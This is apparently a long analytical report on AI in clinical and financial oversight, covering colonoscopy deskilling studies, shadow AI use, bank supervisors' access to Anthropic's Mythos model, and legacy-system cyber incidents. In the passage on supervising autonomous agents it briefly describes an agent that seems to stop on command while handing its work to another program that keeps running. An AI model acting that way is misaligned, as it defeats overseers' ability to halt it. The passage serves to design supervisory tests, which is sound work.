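Testing shows how well the software works, but regular use may also change the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas. These are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

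Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

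Unaided detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors come to rely on the marker and look less carefully without it.

Critics pointed to other changes at the same time. The number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In a comment for the UK's Science Media Centre, republished by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could explain the drop. According to the paper, the number rose because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres filled the gap from their waiting lists. If so, the doctors were not necessarily much busier, but they may have been seeing different patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence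 in Colonoscopy*, added that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28% unaided before the AI arrived. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors to about 34%. Either the loss of skill cancelled the whole benefit of the AI, or something else lowered detection across all examinations that winter. The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

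A Norwegian trial had more reassuring results. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
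|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse without it than at the start. For the experienced doctors, who most resemble those in the Polish study, the odds of a find after AI were an estimated 0.93 times those before, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, though its interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps it. The two studies may also have measured different things, because a doctor who began to miss only tiny growths would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The Norwegian trial had no group without AI either, and three of its inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

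*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it, at one Japanese centre over three years. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started out strong kept improving. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), the British doctors Henry and East pointed out that the unaided examinations in that study found more invasive cancers, and suggested that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths.

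*Reply to Henry and East* answers that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that most were large enough for a doctor to see without help. It attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between patients. It gives the rates as 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31 cases among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A hospital that judged its AI only by the number of adenomas found would not have noticed the gap in cancers.

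Loss of skill is a plausible risk that one weak study supports and two others do not. Budzyń and his co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

### Why keep some practice free of AI

In one of those letters, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that some loss of unaided skill is acceptable. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to others. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measuring performance with and without it separately.

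This advice makes sense even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong. After the CrowdStrike failure, hospitals needed staff who could work on paper, and doctors would likewise have to work without AI if its supplier had an outage. To overrule the software, doctors also need to be able to see what it missed. And a hospital can find out whether its staff are losing skill only if it sometimes switches the AI off. The Polish centres could detect a drop because their trial kept some days free of AI.

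Individual doctors are unlikely to notice a decline in their own work. A clinic would need roughly 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. A doctor who did 100 in each period would reliably detect only a fall to about 12% or lower. A group of clinics can collect enough examinations in a few months, but a small independent hospital might need years.

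Doing one examination in ten without AI would reduce adenoma detection only modestly. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If that gain is real, overall detection would fall by 0.8 points, and about eight of every 1,000 patients would leave with adenomas that AI would have helped find, many of them very small. Hospitals could reduce this loss by using simulators. Staff who never adopted the AI keep their skill but give up the whole gain in detection.

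### What a ban hides

Staff may still use AI in a hospital that bans it. This shadow use does not appear in the hospital surveys above, because managers answered them by reporting what the hospital has installed.

The best recent figures on clinicians come from Wolters Kluwer Health, which has an interest in the result because it sells reference and AI software to hospitals. In December 2025 it surveyed more than 500 US health workers and administrators. Nearly 20% said they had used an unauthorised AI tool at work, and about 10% had done so for direct patient care. About 40% knew of colleagues who had used one. The most common reason was speed.

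The 40% figure sounds worse than it is. If only 5% of staff used such tools and each person knew the habits of ten colleagues, about 40% would know at least one user. The 20% figure is more informative, though staff may hide that they broke the rules, and people who care about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

A ban probably reduces use, but it can reduce visibility more. Suppose 300 hospital staff use a public chatbot on hospital computers, and the network logs every visit. When the hospital blocks the site, 200 of them stop and 100 switch to their own phones. Patient data now leaks through a third as many staff, which is a gain, but the hospital can no longer see any of them. If a patient's notes turn up outside the hospital, it has no record to search, and it can't tell whether the chatbot influenced a diagnosis.

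Banks had seen staff get around bans before chatbots existed. In September 2022 US regulators imposed about $1.8 billion in penalties on large banks and brokers whose staff, some of them senior, had broken the firms' own rules by discussing business on personal phones, through apps such as WhatsApp that the firms did not record. A few months later JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and others restricted ChatGPT. They could block it on work computers, and a bank has more means of policing its staff than a hospital does. Nobody outside the banks knows how much ChatGPT use moved to personal phones.

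The ban gave most of these banks time to build something safer. In 2024, JPMorgan introduced an internal assistant for its staff that runs on outside companies' models under the bank's own controls. The delay was reasonable because it was temporary and protected client data while the bank had no contract with an AI supplier.

In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US government's cyber security agency, CISA, had put unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most staff at the time, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception. CISA said he had permission and that his use was short-term and limited.

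The agency had approved this use, so it was not quite shadow use. The monitoring worked, since automated security warnings picked up the uploads. The failure was in granting an exception to a senior person who wanted the more convenient tool. If he had used his own phone, as the bankers did, there might have been no warning. The department also had its own approved chatbot, which kept material inside federal networks, so having a safe alternative did not prevent the incident.

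### Does an approved tool reduce shadow use?

Many advisers tell institutions to offer a good approved AI tool, reasoning that people who have one will stop using unapproved ones. No study so far has shown this convincingly. Comparing hospitals with and without approved tools would not settle the question, because those with them also tend to have more money, better training and stricter monitoring.

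National figures suggest that approving AI tools reduces unauthorised use less than advocates hope. By autumn 2025, more than three quarters of US hospitals used generative AI, yet nearly a fifth of health workers in the Wolters Kluwer survey reported unauthorised use at the end of that year. There is no comparable earlier survey to show whether that share has fallen.

One likely reason is that approved tools do only particular jobs. Software that drafts notes from a recording doesn't help a doctor with an unusual drug interaction, and in 2025 only a third of hospitals had AI that summarised a patient's chart for the next nursing shift. Staff without an approved tool for a task will still be tempted to use a public one. Since staff broke the rules mainly to save time, an approved tool that is slow or requires several logins may do little to stop them.

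A hospital group could test this cheaply by giving the approved tool to a randomly chosen half of its sites first, then comparing how often people visit public chatbots from each half's networks. It would also need an anonymous survey, because a fall in network traffic could mean that staff had stopped using the chatbots or that they had switched to their phones.

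## Financial supervisors who use less AI than the banks they examine

A hospital that bans AI can search its own network for staff who use it anyway, but a bank supervisor has to rely mainly on legal powers to find out about the systems banks use. Banking is therefore a good case for asking whether an authority must use a technology to oversee it.

### How a supervisor learns about a bank's technology

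The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. *Disciplining Digital Risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a BIS working paper, describes how the ECB gathers information about these banks' computer systems.

- Every bank fills in a yearly questionnaire. It covers security spending, successful attacks, the time taken to detect and recover from them, and systems so old that they are due for replacement. The bank also scores its own controls, and the ECB compares the scores with its own benchmark.
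- Inspectors visit some banks to check that the procedures described on paper exist in practice.
- Some banks must take a test, such as restoring important systems from backups while supervisors watch.
- The ECB analyses what it has collected. It holds data on every large bank, so it can notice a weakness that many of them share.

A supervisor can ask about a technology, inspect it or order a test of it without using it. A bank's answers are limited to what it knows and may make the bank look better than it is. Inspections and tests check those answers, but they require staff who know what to look for. The Pentagon, for example, accepted a security plan that did not mention Microsoft's engineers in China. Using AI would mostly help the supervisor analyze what it learns.

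### The Cambridge survey

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked both authorities and firms about their AI, so its survey is the widest evidence on how the two compare. The 628 respondents were 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 companies that sell AI to the industry, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Together they operate in 151 countries.

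Some 40% of the financial firms reported "advanced" adoption, meaning they were scaling up AI or it was already transforming the organisation, compared with 20% of authorities. Another 33% of authorities were running pilots, and 48% were still exploring AI or barely using it. About 24% of authorities and 5% of firms used no foundation model, while 46% of authorities and 14% of firms used no cloud service.

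The gap is narrower for traditional institutions, which bank supervisors mostly deal with. Fintechs raise the industry's average, and only 30% of traditional institutions reported advanced adoption. Among authorities, 33% in advanced economies were at an advanced stage, about the same as traditional institutions worldwide, compared with about 10% in emerging and developing economies.

The survey also asked authorities what data they collect on AI in the industry. About 120 answered.

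| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption by firms | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Indirect signs of AI adoption | 12% | 28% | 59% |
| AI-driven fraud and disinformation | 9% | 42% | 50% |
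| Discrimination, exclusion or bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Market movements that AI causes to coincide | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Dependence on outside suppliers and coinciding market movements matter most for systemic risk. Fewer than one authority in five collects data on supplier dependence and one in twenty on coinciding market movements. Even if every authority carries out its plans, about 45% will still have no data in early 2028 on which AI suppliers the firms they supervise depend on.

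The report lists several limits. Invitations went out through partner networks, which adds to the survey's likely bias towards organisations keen on AI. Respondents rated their own progress. The three groups did not answer identical questions, the survey covers a single period, and some regions had few respondents. Only two of the 130 authorities were in North America, so readers can learn almost nothing about American supervisors from the figures.

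### Does an authority that uses AI see more?

Accounts of the survey often mention low adoption and missing data together. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, for instance, reported both as reasons to doubt that authorities can monitor powerful AI models. Readers could easily conclude that authorities lack data because they don't use AI.

The survey does not show whether authorities that use more AI are more likely to collect data on firms' adoption, because the report does not break down data collection by how much AI an authority uses. We know only that 25 authorities reported advanced adoption and that 28 collect data on adoption by firms. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about five authorities to fall in both groups (28 × 25/130). If using AI led authorities to collect data, the overlap would be much larger, perhaps 15 or 20. Even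 an overlap of 20 would not prove that using AI was the cause, because an authority with money and skilled staff is more likely to do both.

The evidence on expertise is somewhat better. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, cite a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors, of whom 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. Only 2% of authorities had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions had fully deployed it. They warn that supervisors' slower adoption could limit their ability to judge banks' models.

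The same figures also suggest that authorities can have the capability without using AI widely. If 54% lacked it, up to 46% had it, and nearly all of those must have had no generative AI in sustained use. Some may have overestimated their capability, and others may have learned from pilots or older kinds of AI. Digital Transformation Solutions, one of the organisations behind the article, owns a platform for government technology projects, so it has an interest in authorities adopting more AI.

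### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. According to Start Magazine, Anthropic considered it too powerful for the public and limited access to members of the Project Glasswing programme, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. The first group included only one bank, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

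Supervisors needed to know what an attacker with such a model could do to the banks. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported that by the middle of the month, ECB staff were gathering information about the model and preparing to ask banks how ready they were. But the banks could not tell them much. Michael Theurer, a board member of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said that banks understood the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find. He wanted the EU to officially request access. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, had already argued that all relevant institutions should have the model, partly to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

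By mid-May, large American banks had early access to Mythos and were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, Burger and Becker reported for Reuters. Japan's three largest banks expected access within about two weeks. Euro area banks had no access, and neither did the ECB, whose president, Christine Lagarde, said this put it at a disadvantage. Frank Elderson, vice chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He wanted them to quickly fix even the minor flaws they usually left for the next software update.

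The ECB called banks in during late May, while the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). On 7 July it gave them until 31 October to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks. Canepa, in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, reported that other central banks were less prescriptive:

- Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but preferred to meet banks and share what each side knew about weaknesses. He said, "It's not about issuing edicts."
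- Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, spoke mainly about responsible adoption and wanted a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI.
- The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, called the new models a source of systemic risk. It warned that attacks could spread through shared software and suppliers and even trigger runs on companies or countries that looked less secure.

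The Financial Stability Board (FSB) took a broader and slower approach. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's supervisory board, noted in a June letter to a member of the European Parliament that the FSB had recently published a consultation report on good practice in using AI. According to Buch (2026), the authorities responsible for system-wide stability did not think their existing tools were the best response to cyber risk.

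Euro area banks still had no access to Mythos on 7 July 2026, three months after its release. It is unclear whether they gained access later that year, or whether the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England could run the model themselves.

### Slow adoption or the supplier's choice?

Anthropic's decision about who got Mythos explains most of the gap. More than 85% of the banks under European supervision use AI, according to Buch (2026), in *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*. If readiness to adopt AI had determined who got Mythos, at least one of these banks should have had it by July. The ECB could not have closed the gap by giving its staff more chatbots, because Anthropic wasn't selling it the model it needed.

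Slow adoption may still have mattered a little. A supplier that can admit only a few organisations will probably favour ones it knows that have the engineers to act on the results. An authority with few such engineers would also get less out of the model. These are reasonable guesses, but no public evidence shows that familiarity or engineering staff affected who got access.

The ECB's legal powers did not help it get Mythos either. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in 2025, requires banks to manage their technology risks and lets authorities oversee critical suppliers to the financial sector, but ActuIA points out that it gives nobody a right to use Mythos. A supervisor can compel a bank to open its records, but it has much less power over a foreign company whose product its banks do not use, even if criminals might one day use something similar against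 those banks.

The restricted release was a form of caution, because it gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Europe probably shared some of the benefit, since all customers can install the fixes Microsoft makes to its widely used products, but those fixes did not cover software that European banks had written themselves. The delay therefore reduced everyone's risk from attackers using Mythos, but institutions outside the programme could not see where they were weak.

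### Can legal powers replace adoption?

Many people think supervisors can examine banks' AI without using much AI themselves, just as they examine trading desks without trading, because the law lets them demand documents, enter buildings and order tests. Mythos was an exception because its supplier was outside their reach. For AI inside the banks, supervisors mainly need the legal right to inspect it and enough staff to do so.

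The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test concerned defences against hackers, not AI, but it shows what an authority can achieve with questions and inspections. The ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover if an attacker disabled their critical systems, and each bank answered 395 questions. For 28 of them, supervisors also checked the answers on site and required the bank to carry out a live recovery of its systems.

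The ECB did not automatically raise any bank's capital requirement or publish individual banks' results. It did use the findings in its yearly review of each bank, which can lead to higher requirements. Any effect on banks' behaviour would therefore come mostly from the prospect of close examination.

Abidi and colleagues measured that effect on spending. They estimated how much each bank should have been spending on computer security, given its size, finances, systems and history of attacks. They classed the half of banks that spent least relative to this estimate in 2020 and 2021 as "laggards". They then compared how spending changed at the laggards and at the other banks after the ECB announced the test in March 2023. They left out 2022 because some banks had reported that year's figures after hearing the announcement. They also left out 13 banks that had incomplete records or had not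 been under direct ECB supervision throughout, which left 96.

Average security spending rose by about 45%, and laggards' spending rose by 81% relative to the other banks'. In the unadjusted figures, laggards' spending went from about 53% of the other banks' to about 92%. The laggards' increase came from those that supervisors had followed up intensively, with many findings or queries about their data. Laggards that received little attention showed no statistically significant change.

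The effect may have other explanations. A bank that spends unusually little for two years will often spend more afterwards anyway. The results partly fit this, because the effect came from the banks furthest below their estimates, while those just below the middle behaved like those just above it. Banks were also preparing for DORA, and laggards had more to do. Neither explanation easily explains the difference between laggards that supervisors pressed and those they left alone. But supervisors probably pressed hardest where they found the worst gaps, and those banks might have raised their spending most in any case.

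It is also unclear whether the money made banks safer. Successful attacks fell by 24% at laggards and 3% at other banks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average time to recover from an incident rose in both groups.

The study moderately supports the argument for legal powers. The ECB probably changed banks' behaviour through questionnaires, inspections and a practical test. But legal authority alone was not enough, since the ECB had the same powers over the laggards that did not respond. Supervisors also had to spend time on a bank and find something wrong, and their time is scarce. When the ECB demanded banks' plans for AI-enabled attacks in July 2026, it postponed a separate IT survey to free staff for the work, which delayed the information that survey would have provided.

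Buch told the European Parliament that stress tests, inspections and trial attacks had all found weaknesses in basic security, such as control over who can log in to which systems. So even without Mythos, the ECB could find many of the flaws that an attacker with Mythos might use.

### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

The same methods should work for some questions about AI and fail for others. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites unnamed sources on what supervisors were asking that autumn. Three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve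 their plans for recovering from an attack.

A bank can answer the question about Chinese technology with a list, which a supervisor needs little expertise to read. The list may be incomplete, because a vendor's product may contain a Chinese model that the bank doesn't know about, or staff may use one on their own phones, as some probably did with ChatGPT when banks restricted it. But a supervisor that used a lot of AI itself would also have trouble finding these omissions.

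Supervisors can test recovery plans in practice, as in 2024. They can watch a bank restore its systems without understanding exactly how the attacker got in. They could test dependence on AI similarly, by making a bank run its fraud checks for a day with the model switched off.

The question about autonomous systems is much harder, because a bank may lose control of an agent without realising it, and its managers may sincerely answer that they are in control. To check, a supervisor would want to see the agent refuse work beyond its permissions, stop halfway through a task and leave a full record. Whoever designs those tests needs to know how agents go wrong. For example, an agent might stop on command in a demonstration after passing the work to another program that kept running.

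Supervisors' legal powers also give them access only to what a bank has recorded. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of the firms that answered did not monitor their models for bias. A supervisor that asked those firms for bias monitoring results would get none, although it could order them to start monitoring.

Supervisors probably need some people with practical experience of AI. They can hire these people or train them in a laboratory. Authorities seem to want this, since 79% of those surveyed prioritized investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments.

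### Should authorities build their own AI?

The simplest argument for supervisors using AI themselves is that they have too much to read. Fernández and colleagues describe, among other examples, a tool that Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, developed with the University of Trento to look for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. It cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. At an unnamed central bank, an AI agent that helps analysts decide which risks to examine shortened a review from a week to less than a day. Neither example includes a count of the problems the tool missed, which matters as much as the speed.

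Project Noor, from the BIS's innovation arm, is more directly relevant to the blind spot claim. It aims to give supervisors methods for working out how a bank's AI model reaches its decisions. These could help an examiner question a bank about its lending model.

Building tools may also teach staff how AI works. World Bank staff, in a contribution to the Cambridge report, observed that developing-economy authorities with more advanced generative AI tools had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity and is evidence that practice helps an authority build tools, but it does not show that practice helps an authority judge a bank's tools.

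According to Reuters, the Cambridge report goes further and argues that regulators must adopt AI agents to match the systems they oversee. The argument is persuasive for trading, where an agent could do harm long before a person finished reading the logs. It is weaker for a lending model that a bank updates a few times a year, because examiners have time to test it properly between updates.

A supervisor that uses AI to check a bank's AI also needs the two models to make different mistakes. Suppose a bank's model gets 50 out of 1,000 loan decisions wrong, and the supervisor rechecks them all with a model that is wrong 10% of the time. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the supervisor's model will disagree with about 45 of the 50 bad decisions. It will also wrongly disagree with about 95 good ones, so examiners will have 140 files to read instead of 1,000. If it repeats half of the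 bank's mistakes, it will catch only 25. If the bank and the supervisor use the same model in the same way, the supervisor will catch almost none of the mistakes and may wrongly conclude that the bank's lending is sound.

A single provider's outage could easily affect both supervisors and the firms they oversee. OpenAI's models are the most common among authorities (48% use them) and among firms. Microsoft's cloud is the most common among authorities (39% use it) and among traditional institutions, so an outage at Microsoft could disable a supervisor's systems just when it most needed to know which banks had stopped working. The 46% of authorities with no cloud service are better placed to keep working through such an outage, provided that their old systems are reliable and don't depend on the cloud through a vendor.

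Relying on a supplier can also make that supplier harder to regulate. The Bank of England has overseen Microsoft as a critical supplier since July 2026, and other authorities may take on similar duties. If an authority's examiners could not work without a company's products, the authority might hesitate to push that company to make a costly change. FedRAMP faced a version of this problem when it had to decide on GCC High, which whole departments were already using.

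Authorities can avoid some of this by running models on their own computers, which would also keep confidential bank records away from outside companies. Fernández and colleagues report that many supervisors want control over both data and models, and see open models as one way to get it. But running models in-house takes engineers, and 47% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey said a lack of talent constrained their use of AI.

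Data may be a bigger obstacle. Authorities complain of incomplete, inconsistent or hard-to-combine records, and AI will not fix a return that a bank filled in wrongly. It also cannot analyse information that nobody has collected. Adding a question to the yearly questionnaire to collect that information would cost far less than an AI system.

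## Old systems: exposure to attack and accidental protection

The ageing systems that the ECB asks banks about each year are a cost of slow adoption, because an institution that puts off a new system keeps running the old one. Delay therefore makes it safer only if

risk of the new system > risk of the old system over the same period

The risk of keeping an old system usually grows over time. Suppliers eventually stop issuing patches (updates that fix flaws), attackers keep finding flaws, and the people who understand the system retire. Old systems also use up money that could pay for their replacements. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that federal agencies were spending about three quarters of their computing budgets on running and maintaining existing systems.

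Age is only part of the risk, though. An institution that is slow to buy new systems may still patch its old ones quickly, and one that buys the latest product may neglect it. People often blame old technology for attacks that were caused more by poor maintenance.

### Old technology or neglect?

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread through computer networks around the world, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It infected 37 of them, and the other 44 were disrupted in other ways, for instance because they shut down their email as a precaution. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was more than 19,000. The health department later put the cost at £92 million, mostly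 for repairing systems.

Most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, although many people blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped routinely supporting in 2014. Microsoft had issued a Windows 7 patch 59 days before the attack, and the NHS's computing body had told trusts in March and April to install it. XP may have limited the damage, since the security firm Kryptos Logic found in tests that WannaCry tended to crash XP machines before encrypting anything.

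The auditors also found that the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed its security advice. The computing body had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it could not make them fix anything. These overseers had enough expertise to give the right advice, but they could not see how secure most trusts were and had no authority over any of them.

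In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, discovered that hackers had copied the records of about 22 million people. The stolen data included 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. The agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, told Congress that some of its networks were too old for encryption. That was partly true, but the inspector general's office testified that a few of the breached systems were modern. A Homeland Security official said encryption would not have helped, because the hackers had logged in as a valid user.

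The attackers used a contractor's stolen credentials. The agency did not require everyone to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a smart card. House of Representatives investigators concluded in 2016 that basic controls like this could have delayed or greatly reduced the theft. Federal employees and their families face the consequences, including the theft of fingerprints that cannot be changed.

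The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 began in much the same way. Change, which UnitedHealth bought in 2022, processes insurance claims and payments for a large part of US healthcare. Criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that had no second login check, although UnitedHealth's policy required one. Nine days later they encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million, and the theft exposed the data of about 190 million people. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

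Here old technology did make things worse after the break-in. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told senators that the attack had also locked Change's backups, which predated the takeover, and that the parts already in the cloud came back quickly. He had an interest in blaming systems that UnitedHealth had inherited, but his account is plausible. It suggests that a system's age may matter less for whether attackers get in than for how long the damage lasts. The damage also reached hospitals with excellent computers of their own, which could not get paid.

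In all three cases, a routine precaution would have prevented or limited the attack without the need to replace any system. But old systems can make such precautions harder. Software written for passwords may not accept a smart card, and a hospital may be unable to patch the computer inside a scanner without the manufacturer's approval. Institutions that are slow to replace equipment also often lack enough staff to patch it.

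### The update that some customers never installed

Being behind on software updates occasionally protects an institution. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program. Its supplier, SolarWinds, began sending out these updates in March. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 of Orion's roughly 33,000 customers installed them. The rest, at least 15,000, escaped because they had not updated.

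Their advantage was limited. The hackers later broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or roughly 0.6% of those who had installed the code. Skipping the update therefore removed only a small risk for an ordinary firm. It removed a much larger risk for a government department that the hackers wanted to enter, but not all of it. The acting head of the US cyber security agency, CISA, said in early 2021 that about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, because the hackers had used other ways in. SolarWinds also warned that older versions of Orion were open to a separate attack called Supernova.

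No one could have planned this protection, either. The security company FireEye discovered the tainted code in December 2020, about nine months after the first bad update. To avoid the code by waiting, a customer would have had to leave every other flaw in Orion unpatched for nine months. A delay of a day or two, which would have helped against the CrowdStrike fault, would have made no difference here.

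Blocking outgoing connections from Orion's servers was a cheaper precaution and worked better. The malicious code had to contact the hackers over the internet before they could use it. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking these connections would have neutralised the code, and that some victims with such a firewall had suffered no further intrusion. These organisations had kept Orion up to date while also isolating it.

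### Floppy disks and nuclear weapons

The best-known case of a system protected by its age is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which the US military uses to send messages to its nuclear forces. GAO reported in 2016 that it ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. In October 2019 C4ISRNET reported that the Air Force had replaced the disks with solid-state storage that June. The commander of the unit that runs the system, Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, said it can't be hacked because it doesn't have an IP address.

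An IP address lets other machines reach a computer over the internet, so Rossi was praising the system's isolation. He was speaking four months after the Air Force had replaced the floppy disks with more modern storage. The system remained isolated, which suggests that the disks themselves added little security. They did make maintenance harder, because spare parts were difficult to find.

There is no public information on whether anyone ever tried to attack the system, so its clean record is weak evidence. Isolation can also fail. In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB stick into a military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread to the Pentagon's classified networks. Few institutions can copy the nuclear system, which passes short messages among a known group of users. A hospital, for example, has to exchange records with insurers, laboratories and other hospitals all day.

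### What faster attackers change

Deciding whether to delay an update is a smaller version of deciding whether to adopt a new system. Suppose a bad update and a successful attack would each cost a bank 100 units. If one update in 1,000 has a serious fault that other users would discover within a week, waiting a week saves the bank 0.1 units per update on average. But waiting also leaves open the flaw that the update fixes. If attackers have a 1 in 5,000 chance of exploiting that flaw against the bank during the week, waiting costs 0.02 units on average, so the bank should wait. If the chance is 1 in 500, waiting costs 0.2 units, and the bank should install the update at once.

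AI raises the second probability. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after it is patched, which used to take skill and time. In May 2026 the ECB's Frank Elderson warned that AI models can now do this within minutes of a patch's release, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. In controlled tests, Anthropic's Mythos model produced a working attack on the first attempt more than 83% of the time. Anthropic expected adversaries to match it within six to twelve months.

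This reverses part of the claim that slow adoption acts as a brake. Late adopters of a new product can learn from earlier adopters' problems, but an institution that patches late gains much less, because attackers can learn from each patch what to look for in machines that lack it. Owners of unsupported software are worse off still, because AI can find flaws in old programs too and no patch will come.

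Before any of this took effect, institutions were already getting slower at dealing with flaws that attackers are known to use. The phone company Verizon tracks this in its research on security incidents. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives Verizon's latest figures for more than 13,000 organisations, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI flaw-finding. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports related measures from Qualys, which supplied patching records. The last row of the table comes from Google's security researchers, whose findings appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

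| Measure | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited flaws that organisations had fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances of these flaws still open four weeks after CISA listed them | 27% | 35% |
| Median time from detecting an instance to closing it | 9 days | 9 days |
| Average time from a patch's release to the first attack | −1 day | −7 days |

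The gap between 9 and 43 days probably arises because Qualys measures how long each instance of a flaw takes to fix, while Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to fix the flaw everywhere. The last machines to be patched matter most, since WannaCry needed only one unpatched computer to get into a network.

Caution explains little of this slowness. Abbasi found that organisations closed more of these flaws than in any earlier year, but the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that people cannot keep up and that software should do most of the patching automatically. Qualys sells tools for managing flaws, so it gains if customers agree. Automatic patching would also have delivered the compromised SolarWinds update quickly.

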